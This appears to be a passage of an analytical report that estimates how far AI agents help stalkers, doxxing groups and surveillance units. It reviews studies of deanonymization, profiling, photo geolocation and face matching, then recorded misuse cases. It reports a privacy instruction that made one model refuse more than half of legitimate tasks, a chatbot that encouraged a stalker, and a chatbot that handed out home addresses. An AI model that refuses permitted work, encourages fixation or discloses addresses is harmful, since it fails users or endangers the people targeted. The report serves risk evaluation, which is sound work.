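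An instruction to protect privacy cut the success rate for identifying a particular person to 2% for GPT-5 and 3% for Claude 4.5. But with the instruction, Claude 4.5 completed only 45% of the legitimate work, down from 99%. An attacker who controls the model's instructions could also leave this one out.

InferLink is better suited to comparing conditions than to estimating danger. Its tables are tiny and always contain a match, and its score counts a correct identification at any point in the conversation but doesn't penalize wrong names. The setup is also closer to that of an employer or a surveillance unit with two databases than to that of a stalker reading a forum. On real chat logs, where a match wasn't guaranteed, an agent working through 30 conversations identified one person from a group of at most 12 possible users.

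### Whether this is evidence of uplift

Neither study timed human investigators, though Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours. Their baseline is an adapted version of the Netflix method, which was designed for tables of ratings and identified almost nobody from ordinary posts. A person without AI would read the posts and use a search engine, and would surely do better than 0.1%. The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% therefore measures progress in software and greatly overstates uplift.

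The Netflix rerun by Ko and colleagues comes closer to measuring uplift as defined, because it compares GPT-5 with a strong older method. GPT-5 beat that method by 19 percentage points with two ratings and by almost nothing with eight. But the older method needs an expert to run it, so a novice might gain much more from GPT-5.

Older tests give some idea of what people can do by hand. d'Entremont and colleagues describe one for the ONS in which researchers tried to match 50 people to their anonymized answers in a labor survey, knowing that all 50 had taken part. The researchers spent about three hours per person searching the web, and longer on the most visible people. They correctly matched 6 of the 50, or 12 when they also bought commercial data. An evaluator can't subtract these rates from the agent's because survey answers are too different from forum posts. Paleka and colleagues compared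 agents with human investigators, but the task was profiling volunteers instead of linking accounts.

The choice of targets probably inflates recall, and not only in the Hacker News test. The split Reddit histories came from people with at least 200 comments over three years. The people in *AgentDoxx* had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. None of these groups includes people who change details on purpose or delete old posts. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts. Even if that rate carries over, precision will fall when fewer targets are identifiable.

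Both studies also stop at identifying people. Neither tested finding an address, checking that it was current or contacting anyone, so the effect on completed attacks still depends on those later steps.

The results are strong evidence that linking has become cheap and works well for people who post a lot about their own interests and career history. To estimate uplift from them, an evaluator could give human searchers a sample of the same stripped Hacker News profiles, mixed with some whose owners can't be found.

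## Retesting with images, faces and agents

The tests of identification from text all stop once a model names someone. Agents that can also look at photographs might help with later steps, such as by working out where someone took a picture or by comparing two faces. An evaluator who has found the limiting step for a text model therefore has to test every step again for each new kind of tool.

### Building a profile from a name

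*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called IcebergExplorer that builds a profile of a named person. It starts with the person's full name and main affiliation, such as a university. In each round, it searches the web, throws out results that look irrelevant, reads the remaining pages and pictures, and checks that they concern the right person. It then corrects the profile and looks for gaps to fill in the next round. It also draws conclusions that don't appear on any single page.

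The agent starts with a name, so it skips deanonymization. The results are relevant to an attacker who already knows who the target is, such as an acquaintance or someone obsessed with a public figure. They don't show whether the agent could find the owner of an anonymous account.

The targets were 30 consenting researchers, chosen at random from the first authors at a computer science conference. Chen and colleagues chose researchers because so much accurate information about them is public, which makes the test close to a worst case. For comparison, human experts also profiled people.

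| Searcher | Time per person | Facts found | Facts correct | Genuine photo of the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1,094 seconds | 15.4 | 100% | 40% |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,257 seconds | 95.9 | 93.05% | 83.33% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 315 seconds | 70.3 | 92.44% | 77.27% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 810 seconds | 100.7 | 79.21% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary search and reasoning | 278 seconds | 9.2 | 92.39% | 0% |

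The last row shows the most accurate of the ordinary chatbots and research tools in the comparison. Every one of these tools that received a photo score got 0%. The photo score measures whether a searcher who has a person's name can find a real picture of them, which is a different and easier task than naming a stranger from their face.

Chen and colleagues summarize their results as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. The GPT-4o version was that fast and accurate, but the $3 figure is for the Gemini 2.5 Pro version, which took 21 minutes per person, slightly longer than the experts. The agent's main advantage was finding about six times as many facts as the experts did.

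A second test is more informative about ordinary people. Thirty volunteers from a range of occupations let the agent profile them and then checked the results. With GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts, but only 70% of the web pages it collected were correct. The agent found a genuine photo for 60% of the volunteers.

The number of facts is a poor guide to danger, though, because the most common ones concerned people's accomplishments and online presence, and a stalker may need only a current address. One volunteer's profile revealed a routine, which is much more useful to a stalker than a list of publications. The agent worked out from posts about cafes and restaurants that this person worked in one city and spent weekends in another, where the family home was, and the volunteer confirmed this.

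### A thousand profiles

An expert's 1,094 seconds cost about $15, assuming $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani calculated for an FBI agent. The AI agent costs about $3, a fifth as much, which is a much smaller saving than the eighteenfold one Paleka and colleagues found. Someone who values their time at less than $10 an hour would save no money by using the AI agent. Saving $12 hardly matters to a stalker with one target.

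Profiling a thousand targets would take one expert 304 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks, and cost $15,200. The agent would cost under $3,000. The Gemini version would take longer than the expert if it profiled one person at a time, but an attacker could run a hundred copies at once and finish in about three and a half hours, if the search services and the model's developer allowed that much traffic.

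Somebody then has to check the results, because the thousand profiles would contain about 96,000 facts, some 6,700 of them wrong. If each profile takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 83 hours and adds about $4,200 at the same wage. That raises the total to roughly $7,200, from about a fifth of the cost of doing everything by hand to about half. For a group with a long list of names, the limiting step moves from searching to checking.

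### From photo to place

Image geolocation means working out where a photo was taken using what it shows, without any location data in the file. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 photos they took with iPhones across six Californian cities. They staged many of the photos to look like things people post, including selfies and pictures of homes. They compared 13 models with 268 people from a crowdwork site, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation.

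The median error was 37 km for the humans, 4.4 km for GPT-5 and 4.6 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luo and colleagues also counted how often guesses fell within 564 meters (1,850 feet), the radius within which California law treats a location as precise. Humans came that close on 6.0% of the photos, GPT-5 on 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 19.7%.

The median can mislead because it leaves out photos the model didn't answer. GPT-4o had a median error of 0.4 km, but it gave a usable answer for only 13% of the photos, presumably the easier ones. It located 6.0% of all the photos to within 564 meters, no better than the humans.

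This comes closer to measuring uplift than most of the text studies because it includes people working without a model. But a stalker would probably persist longer than crowdworkers, and the models worked alone instead of helping people search.

Giving a model more tools has helped only slightly. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that estimates how hard a photo is to locate, then chooses from several methods, including searching the web for similar images. On 1,000 Flickr photos, the agent identified the correct city about 30% of the time, compared with about 28% for OpenAI's o3 on its own.

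The agent also guessed much more often. On difficult photos, o3 answered "unknown" 45.8% of the time and the agent 22.6%, but the agent named the right country only 4.6 percentage points more often, so most of its additional answers must have been wrong. When it gave an answer, o3 named the right country roughly 65% of the time, compared with roughly 52% for the agent. An attacker who travels to the places a model suggests might therefore be better off using o3.

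### City, street and home

City-level results can sound alarming but be nearly useless for finding a home. The table compares the main results.

| Photos | Searcher | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged private photos in California | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 12.1% |
| Same | GPT-5 | 32.2% | 13.5% |
| Street panoramas from large cities worldwide | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% within 25 km | 49.0% within 1 km |
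| Flickr photos | Gemini 3.8 Flash | not listed | 24.3% within 1 km |
| Same | GPT-6.1 Sol | not listed | 17.2% within 1 km |

The first two rows come from *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which ran models on the California photos before testing a defense. Both models named the right state over 91% of the time, so the steep drop comes after the state level. Zhang and colleagues found city accuracy typically below 24% on the same photos. The results may differ because the two papers marked answers differently.

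The panoramas come from *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025). They show all four directions from a public street, often with signs and shopfronts, which explains much of the difference. Zhang and Cheng also noticed that models tended to be either very close or very far off, depending on whether the picture contained one decisive clue, which a picture of somebody's sofa usually lacks.

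The newest results are from *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). Neither of the two 2026 models in the table is its developer's most powerful, so the figures probably understate what is possible now. However, the models may have seen some of these Flickr photos in training, which would make them look more capable than they are.

Jiang and colleagues mainly studied a flaw in the benchmarks. Specialized geolocation tools compare a photo with a large collection of photos from known places. For 75% of the Flickr test photos, the collection included other pictures by the same photographer, so a tool could score well by recognizing the photographer's camera and habits. When they removed those photographers' pictures from the collection, the best specialized tool's accuracy within 1 km fell to 12.1%, compared with 25.1% when they removed the same number of pictures at random.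 Gemini 3.8 Flash came first once those photographers' pictures were removed.

*Pinpoint* (2026) also describes strong geolocation without a large language model, using a big index of reference images. If attackers can get such tools, an evaluator should give them to the control group. But the tools' published scores may be too high for a target whose other photos aren't in the index. If the target has just moved, a tool that recognizes her photographic habits may point to her old neighborhood.

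A guess within 564 meters still doesn't identify a home, because a circle of that radius covers one square kilometer, which in a suburb might contain a thousand homes. Photos of homes were also harder to locate. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, accuracy at that distance was 11 percentage points lower for photos showing a home but no people than for photos of a person in public. It was another 3 points lower for photos of a person at home.

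These tests use one photo at a time, but an attacker may have dozens. If each photo gave an independent 12% chance of finding the right street, ten photos would give a 72% chance of at least one right guess. The real figure is lower, because photos taken in the same living room aren't independent and the attacker would still have to work out which guess to believe, but it may still be above 12%. An evaluator could measure it by giving searchers everything a volunteer has posted since moving house.

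*Not Where You Think* (2026) offers a better starting set than most. It contains 525 ordinary photos from around the world, 150 of them residential, and leaves out pictures that resemble landmarks.

Defenses can also lower the figures. Xu and colleagues edited small parts of each photo to weaken or replace telling details, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's city accuracy on the California photos from 44.6% to 11.8%. Deleting one clue may not be enough, because a model can use others. Editing your own photos before posting them also doesn't protect you from photos that friends or relatives post of your home.

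### Connecting scattered pictures and documents

An attacker may have a face from one site, a document from another and a travel photo from a third. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell that such things belong to the same person. It uses 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. Tasks include deciding whether two images show the same person and following a chain from a face to a place to an identity.

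GPT-5's score of 0.46 out of 1 on these tasks is less reassuring than it looks, because the model refused 45% of them and was right 91% of the time when it answered. GPT-4o similarly scored 0.56 overall and 0.92 when it answered. The scores without refusals may slightly overstate the models' ability if the refused tasks were harder.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly didn't refuse. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 0.87, and a version an eighth of the size did almost exactly as well. A developer's refusals therefore limit only attackers who depend on that developer's model. Refusal rates also differed by language, with GPT-5 refusing 43% of the English tasks and 56% of the Chinese ones.

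Sun and colleagues deliberately left out database searches and the collection of material by agents. They gave the models the right evidence to connect, so the results measure how well models do once the attacker already has the pictures. The test also used only forty invented people, far fewer than the candidates on a real social network.

Still, this is the best evidence that models could help with confirmation, which became the limiting step for careful attackers once linking took little effort. For example, if an account has posted its owner's face, a doxxing group with a suspected name could check it by finding a photo of the named person and comparing the two.

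How much time this saves depends on how often both photos exist. If a third of the accounts show their owner's face, and an agent finds a photo of the named person 60% of the time, as it did for Chen and colleagues' volunteers, the group could check a fifth of its names almost instantly. If each of the others still took three hours, the checker in the earlier example would get through 12.5 names a week instead of 10, and confirmation would still be the limiting step.

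### Naming a stranger's face

To name a stranger from a photo, a system needs a searchable index of faces that includes the stranger, with names or links attached. Even a model that compares faces perfectly can't identify the stranger without such an index. Much older face recognition software may be enough if the index is good.

I-XRAY, a 2024 demonstration by two Harvard students, combined camera glasses with face search and people-search sites. *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition, describes the students looking at strangers on a train and getting their names, home addresses and relatives on a phone within seconds. The students joined three existing tools, and a language model agent makes that step easier. The demonstration showed that this can work, but an evaluator can't infer from it how often it would.

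As with text, a bigger index contains more lookalikes. If software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through a million faces produces about one false match, and a search through a billion about a thousand. A customer quoted on CaraComp's page claims "99.5% accuracy". If that meant one false match in every 200 comparisons, a search through a million faces would return 5,000 wrong people. An accuracy figure for face search means little without the size of the index and the rate of false matches.

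In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put an unreleased face recognition feature, NameTag, into the app for its camera glasses. According to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), the app was on more than 50 million phones, and NameTag would have compared faces with profiles stored on the wearer's device. The feature didn't appear to be switched on (Horne, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, 2026). Meta called it exploratory. The company removed the code a day after WIRED's story (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026).

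Whom the glasses can identify depends heavily on where the profiles come from. If they cover only people the wearer has met, the glasses can remind him of a colleague's name but can't identify a woman on a train. If the same software could search profiles from a whole social network, it could name many strangers without any improvement in face matching.

Camera glasses make it easier to get the photo. Horne also mentions owners who physically disable the light that shows the glasses are recording. Kimery (July 2026) reported new measures against this tampering in *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions*. But most attackers could already take a discreet photo with a phone, so the glasses only make it less awkward.

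To estimate uplift, an evaluator should give the control group whatever face search the attacker could already buy. If a person can upload a photo to a face search site and type the resulting name into a people-search site, an agent that does both saves only a few minutes. The agent would provide much more uplift if it could identify someone from several poor photos that face search fails on, which the evaluator could test with volunteers.

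### Which constraints move for each attacker

Multimodal agents plausibly make it easier to work out where a photo was taken, put a name to a face, and confirm a match. How much easier depends on what an agent can access as well as on its ability. It can't read a private account or geolocate photos that were never posted.

The largest change from the text-only results is for a former partner whose victim has fled. Linking accounts to names didn't help him, but a model that recognizes the town in the background of her new profile picture might. In the earlier example, he had a 5% chance of finding her new address and a 1.5% chance of completing the whole chain. If photos raised his chance of finding the address to 10%, his chance of completing the chain would double to 3%. This depends on her, or someone close to her, posting photos he can see.

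AI still mostly can't find a person's current location. A photo shows where somebody was when they took it, and they may post it a week later. An agent can sometimes infer a routine, as it did for the volunteer with two cities, but predicting where someone will be is harder than working out where they were. The best test would give an agent a volunteer's posts up to a set date and compare its predictions with where the volunteer went afterward.

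Agents also do little to help an attacker physically approach the target. They may slightly reduce the fear of being caught, since an attacker no longer needs an investigator, but a commercial AI service may keep a record of the search. It is unclear which effect is bigger.

The judgments in the table are provisional, and the last column gives a result that should change each one.

| Attacker | What moves | What remains | What would overturn this |
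|---|---|---|---|
| Partner who still has access | Almost nothing | Fear of police or court action | Agents give partners information about movements that the victim's phone doesn't |
| Former partner, victim has fled | Photo to place | Private accounts; relatives' silence; the exact home; the approach | With all of a volunteer's posts since a move, searchers find the new home no more often with an agent than without |
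| Acquaintance | Cheap background details; perhaps a home address | Fear of exposure; live location | An agent predicts a volunteer's week much better than a colleague can |
| Stranger who starts with a public name | Little, since the search was already cheap | Live location; distance; the approach | Timed searches show that most people fail to find the address by hand but succeed with an agent |
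| Stranger who starts with an account or a face | Face to name, photo to place and confirmation, if there are photos and a face index | The approach; fear of arrest | People with ordinary face search do as well as people with an agent, or most matches turn out to be lookalikes |
| Online group that doxxes many | Profiling time; some confirmation | Checking the rest; platforms removing posts | Checking an agent's answer takes as long as doing the search by hand, or takes only minutes even without photos |
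| State or commercial surveillance unit | Analysts' reading and matching time, especially where it already has a face index | Legal limits; political cost; errors at scale | Work records show that analysts spend little of their time on reading and matching |

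## Checking the result against recorded misuse

Records of misuse can show whether predictions based on tests and price lists hold for real attackers. In the earlier example, AI only doubled a doxxing group's output because confirming names became the limiting step. A real group in that position should see a similarly modest rise, and its members should start complaining about how long it takes to check names.

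### Inferring a limiting step from incidents

An evaluator reading incident reports should check which step the attackers used AI for, whether they then completed more attacks, and what they did next.

Which step an attacker gave to a model is usually the easiest thing to learn from a recorded case, but it is weak evidence by itself that the step was limiting. People give a model the work it does well, and an attacker may ask a chatbot for an address only because it is already open on their phone. It helps to ask what the attacker would have used instead. If a $3 people-search report would have given the same address, the step probably wasn't limiting.

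A rise in completed attacks is stronger evidence, provided there is a comparison group. Suppose users of one forum adopt an AI tool and go from posting 4 dossiers a week to 10, while users of a similar forum without the tool go from 4 to 6. If the two forums would otherwise have followed the same trend, the tool accounts for 4 of the first forum's 6 additional weekly dossiers.

Attackers' later behavior can show which step now limits them. A group that no longer has trouble finding names may recruit people to check them or build a tool for the next step.

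| Pattern in the records | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers give a step to AI and complete more attacks | The step was limiting | More attackers, a new grievance, or better detection |
| Attackers give a step to AI and complete no more attacks | Another step was limiting | They cut staff or took time off instead; there are too few cases to see a rise |
| Attackers complain about a later step, or build tools for it | That step now limits them | The complaints come from a few fussy users |
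| Attackers already had a cheap substitute | The step wasn't limiting | AI reaches targets that the substitute misses |
| AI influenced the attack but did none of the steps | The chain is missing a step, such as deciding to go ahead | The attacker would have gone ahead anyway |

### What the records leave out

Incident records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Colton (2026), in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, reports on a Florida man whom the chatbot service itself had flagged. A stalker who runs a downloaded model at home can't be caught that way. The records also omit anyone who gave up a planned attack because of a chatbot's replies.

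The records also don't include the total number of stalking cases, which is needed to put the number involving AI in context. About 3.4 million Americans were stalked in 2019. If 1% of a similar number of stalkers asked a chatbot for help, there would be 34,000 cases involving AI each year, even if all of them would have happened anyway. National surveys can't show whether AI increases stalking either. If AI raised stalking by strangers by 10%, total stalking would rise by only about 1.8%, which is too small to separate from the effect of changes in the questionnaire.

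Many of the most detailed reports of misuse come from the companies whose models were misused. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic has a reason to look vigilant, although it also reports several requests that its safeguards failed to stop. Outside commentary doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. In October 2026, three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, analyzed surveillance cases in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, which points out that every case it discusses came from Anthropic.

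Public databases have a different weakness in that they rely heavily on news stories and court documents. The AI Incident Database lists several articles and announcements about a single stalker, so an evaluator needs to count cases instead of articles. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) describes a test by journalists in which the chatbot disclosed real people's addresses, so it isn't evidence of a completed attack.

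### Doxxing tools on an imageboard

Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* describes users of an imageboard, an anonymous forum for posting pictures and text, who have built several AI doxxing tools since October 2025. *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (Antipov, 2026) gives more detail from the investigation that Open Measures published in July. The researchers found discussions of at least three tools, and finished dossiers on at least four private people. The developers had connected existing language models to services that search leaked data, rather than training their own models. Users tried one tool on real targets and suggested improvements, which its developer gradually added. The maker of another tool, which appeared in March 2026, described it as fully autonomous.

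These tools mainly replace the work of collecting records about a person and finding contact details. Users start with a name or other information, and the tools seem to match records rather than recognize anyone from their writing.

For many targets, these steps were probably not limiting. The security company Recorded Future (2024) judged that violent extremists in the US need only basic details, such as a home address or phone number, to go on to further threats against a target. People-search sites already sold those details for a few dollars. Barnett (2026) similarly writes in *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, a guide from the digital rights group EFF, that doxxers can often use legal and accessible means. The tools could matter more to users with no search skills, or when the target's details aren't on people-search sites.

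If collecting records had been the limiting step and the tools can do it in minutes, users should have produced far more than four dossiers in about nine months. But four is a minimum, and people may share dossiers privately. Without a count of the dossiers that users compiled by hand before October 2025, we can't tell whether the tools raised the number.

The users' complaints fit the prediction better. According to Antipov, some users warned that the models mixed up different people or invented details, as we would expect if checking had become the main difficulty. This is only weak support, because a group that doesn't mind accusing the wrong person can ignore the warnings and publish.

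The leaked data may also matter more than the model. Open Measures found users combining old fragments of data to identify and attack new targets, but it isn't clear that they needed AI for this. A test of such a tool should therefore give two groups the same mock database of invented people, and give only one group the model.

By September, use of the tools was still mostly limited to the one imageboard, although the researchers had also seen them mentioned on another forum and in a Discord channel. Open Measures sells monitoring to security teams, so it has a reason to stress the threat. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, separately describes AI tools for doxxing, harassment and extortion that sellers market to extremists. This marketing suggests that sellers expect demand, but it isn't evidence that their customers complete more attacks.

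### State and commercial surveillance

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. The largest change in staffing was at a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but according to Anthropic, it is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

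In the detailed account of this operation, one operator ran four workstreams at once. Claude translated and summarized source material, then drafted and formatted dossiers on people ranging from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. Humans still chose the targets, supplied the templates and decided what to look for, including scandals that the authorities could use as leverage.

Reading, translating and writing had clearly taken a lot of labor, but the staff cuts make it less certain that these tasks were the limiting step. If the unit had been short of finished reports, it would probably have kept its analysts and produced many more. Cutting the teams suggests that it wanted similar work for less money, though Anthropic gives no earlier output figure, so output may also have risen. The alternative to AI was the analysts, whom the unit had previously been able to afford.

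Someone also has to read the reports and act on them. If the office produces 3,000 investigations a month and officials spend an hour reading each, that would take about 19 people working full time. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the authorities then pressured or detained, so an evaluator can't count thousands of investigations as thousands of completed attacks.

Other operations in the report used AI for quite different work:

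| Operation | What AI did | What people still did | Substitute without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service | Wrote much of the software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards | Chose the design; removed a check for a warrant | Hired engineers, or a surveillance company |
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Built tools for identifying people; helped pick 39 opposition accounts from 155,216 posts | Supplied the posts; took orders from senior officials | Programmers, older analysis software, and a lot of reading |
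| A Chinese operation to recruit Uyghurs in Syria | Profiled people; wrote and translated messages in the local Arabic dialect | Collected the group chats; offered payment | Arabic-speaking staff |
| An Iran-linked operation against people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Gathered and analyzed public information on hundreds of people | Supplied the list of targets | Analysts searching public sources |

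Reading 155,216 posts at 15 seconds each would take one person about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. Avoiding that work would save a small unit substantial time, but a state agency could manage it without AI. One of the Iranian units claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in one year, but there is no figure for the year before it had Claude.

The Malian case is the best candidate for AI removing a limiting step, because a single consultant did the work of an engineering team. But the state could perhaps have bought a similar system, and only the state could give it access to the phone networks. The consultant also chose to remove the legal limit by having the warrant check taken out of the component that compiles dossiers. The finished system runs on local models, and Anthropic's ban didn't stop it. A test of how well Claude finds people would have missed this contribution,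 because Claude's job was to help build the system.

In Syria, AI helped the operator act on the information. The operator knew no Arabic but kept up conversations over several days, with Claude translating replies in real time. Claude refused some of the most serious requests. Anthropic suspects that the operator planned to hand the contacts to a case officer. The operation is a reason to treat sending messages, where a model can do much of the work, as a separate step from turning up at someone's door.

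Some requests probably gave the attackers little uplift. A Chinese security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, details that the organizers of a public march normally announce.

Anthropic also found a commercial surveillance platform that used Claude to sort batches of about 25 social media posts by the writers' location, demographic group and politics. Anthropic linked the platform to an Israeli-Singaporean company. The platform was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. Its features closely matched those in a company brochure that journalists had reported on in February 2023, so the company was probably offering similar surveillance before it used Claude.

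### A home address from a chatbot

Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes a test in which the news site Futurism gave the free web version of xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 private people. Grok immediately returned a correct current home address for 10 of them. It returned an old address for 7 and a correct work address for 4. In a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, and it refused only once. These counts add up to 34, so some probably overlap. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

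Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%. The journalists could tell which addresses were right, but a stranger with only a name would have had to check the answers, and most of the answers weren't a current home address.

Grok did the address search, which was already the easiest step to buy. Sherman notes that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker listed as the source of at least some of the addresses. For those addresses, Grok saved its user a few dollars and a few minutes, so this step probably wasn't limiting for a determined attacker. It might have been limiting for someone acting on impulse who would give up at a payment page.

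Futurism tested Grok on 33 names without a control group. The address vendor in the Sister Study failed on only about 12% of lookups, but it had birth dates and old addresses to work from. Looking up Futurism's 33 names on people-search sites would have shown whether Grok found anyone a cheap report would have missed.

### Encouragement from a chatbot

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from the Pittsburgh area, harassed and threatened women in several states. A grand jury indicted him on 14 counts (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*, 2025). He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026), and a court sentenced him to years in prison that October (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing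 women online*, 2026).

Court Watch reports that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". The indictment alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to keep making his threatening podcast despite the "haters", and to visit more gyms to find women. According to The Star (2025), he allegedly told authorities that ChatGPT had predicted he would find a wife at a "boutique gym or in an athletic community". Many of the alleged incidents happened at gyms, where he went looking for women. His guilty plea doesn't establish how much the chatbot influenced him.

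If the allegations are true, AI affected whether he wanted to continue and where he looked for women, but it didn't replace any of the six steps in the chain. He could find women by going to a gym, so a test of search ability would have shown near-zero uplift.

It is unclear whether motivation was the limiting step for Dadig. He might have carried on without encouragement, or found it from listeners or an online forum. But even a small effect on motivation could matter across many people. Suppose 1,000 people each know where someone they are fixated on lives, and 20 of them would go there. If chatbots persuaded another 10 to go, visits would rise by half even if searching got no easier. If chatbots instead talked 10 of the 20 out of going, visits would fall by half, but incident reports would not record the visits they prevented.

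An evaluator can safely test part of this by giving models long invented conversations with a fixated user. Trained raters who don't know which model wrote a reply could then judge whether it encourages the user to make contact. This would measure how models behave but not what their users do afterward.

AI can also help with the harassment itself when stalkers already know their victims. WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026) reports on a man accused of stalking former partners and using AI to make obscene material. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and publishing digital forgeries, among other charges. He could have used ordinary image-editing software instead, but that takes more skill.

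### Revising the cost table and the choice of test

Incident reports seldom include prices or success rates, so they are more useful for correcting the list of steps than for changing the numbers. A single case can justify adding a step, though not an estimate of how often that step succeeds.

Researchers have tested linking an account to a name from its posts more than any other step, but it hardly appears in these records. Most of the attackers started with names, a target list or a database, or met their victims in person, which is a reason to give linking less weight for those attackers. Its near absence from the records isn't evidence that linking is rare, because a victim may never learn how an attacker identified them.

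New research can fill some of the gaps that incidents leave. Volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues estimated how long a person would need to produce the AI-written dossier on them, and the median was 30 hours. That comes to $1,500 at $50 an hour, compared with nearly $300 for the study's investigators, who answered specific questions. The volunteers' figure is a guess about someone else's job, so both numbers belong in the table as a range. The agent also found one volunteer's home address even though the volunteer didn't think it was "recorded anywhere on the internet". If agents can do this often, they could help a former partner find a victim who has kept her new address off people-search sites.

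| Step | Change to the cost table | Change to the choice of test |
|---|---|---|
| Collect traces | Add a row for compiling a profile of a named person: $300 to $1,500 without AI | For a surveillance unit, count the reports that officials use, not the reports that AI writes |
| Link them to a name | None | Lower priority for attackers who start with names or a database |
| Find an address | Keep the price; add an unknown failure rate for people who search with only a name | Look up the same names on people-search sites; include addresses that those sites don't list |
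| Confirm it is the right person | Record time spent on invented details separately | Higher priority for doxxing groups |
| Keep the location current | None | None |
| Act on it | Separate sending messages from going in person; add the cost of a translator | Test whether AI helps people hold a conversation in a language they don't speak |
| Decide to go ahead | New row, with no price and an unknown rate | Rate models' replies to invented users who are fixated on someone |

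The new row can change which test should come first. Suppose 10% of the stalkers with one target in the earlier calculation would go ahead without AI once they had a confirmed address, and chatbots could plausibly change that to anything from 8% to 15%. With every other step at the middle of its range, between 1.4% and 2.7% of attempts would end in a completed attack, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. The gap is 1.0 points for linking and 0.8 for confirmation, so the decision to go ahead would be the most valuable step to test, although it is also much harder to test than linking. If the plausible range were 9% to 14%, linking would narrowly come first again.
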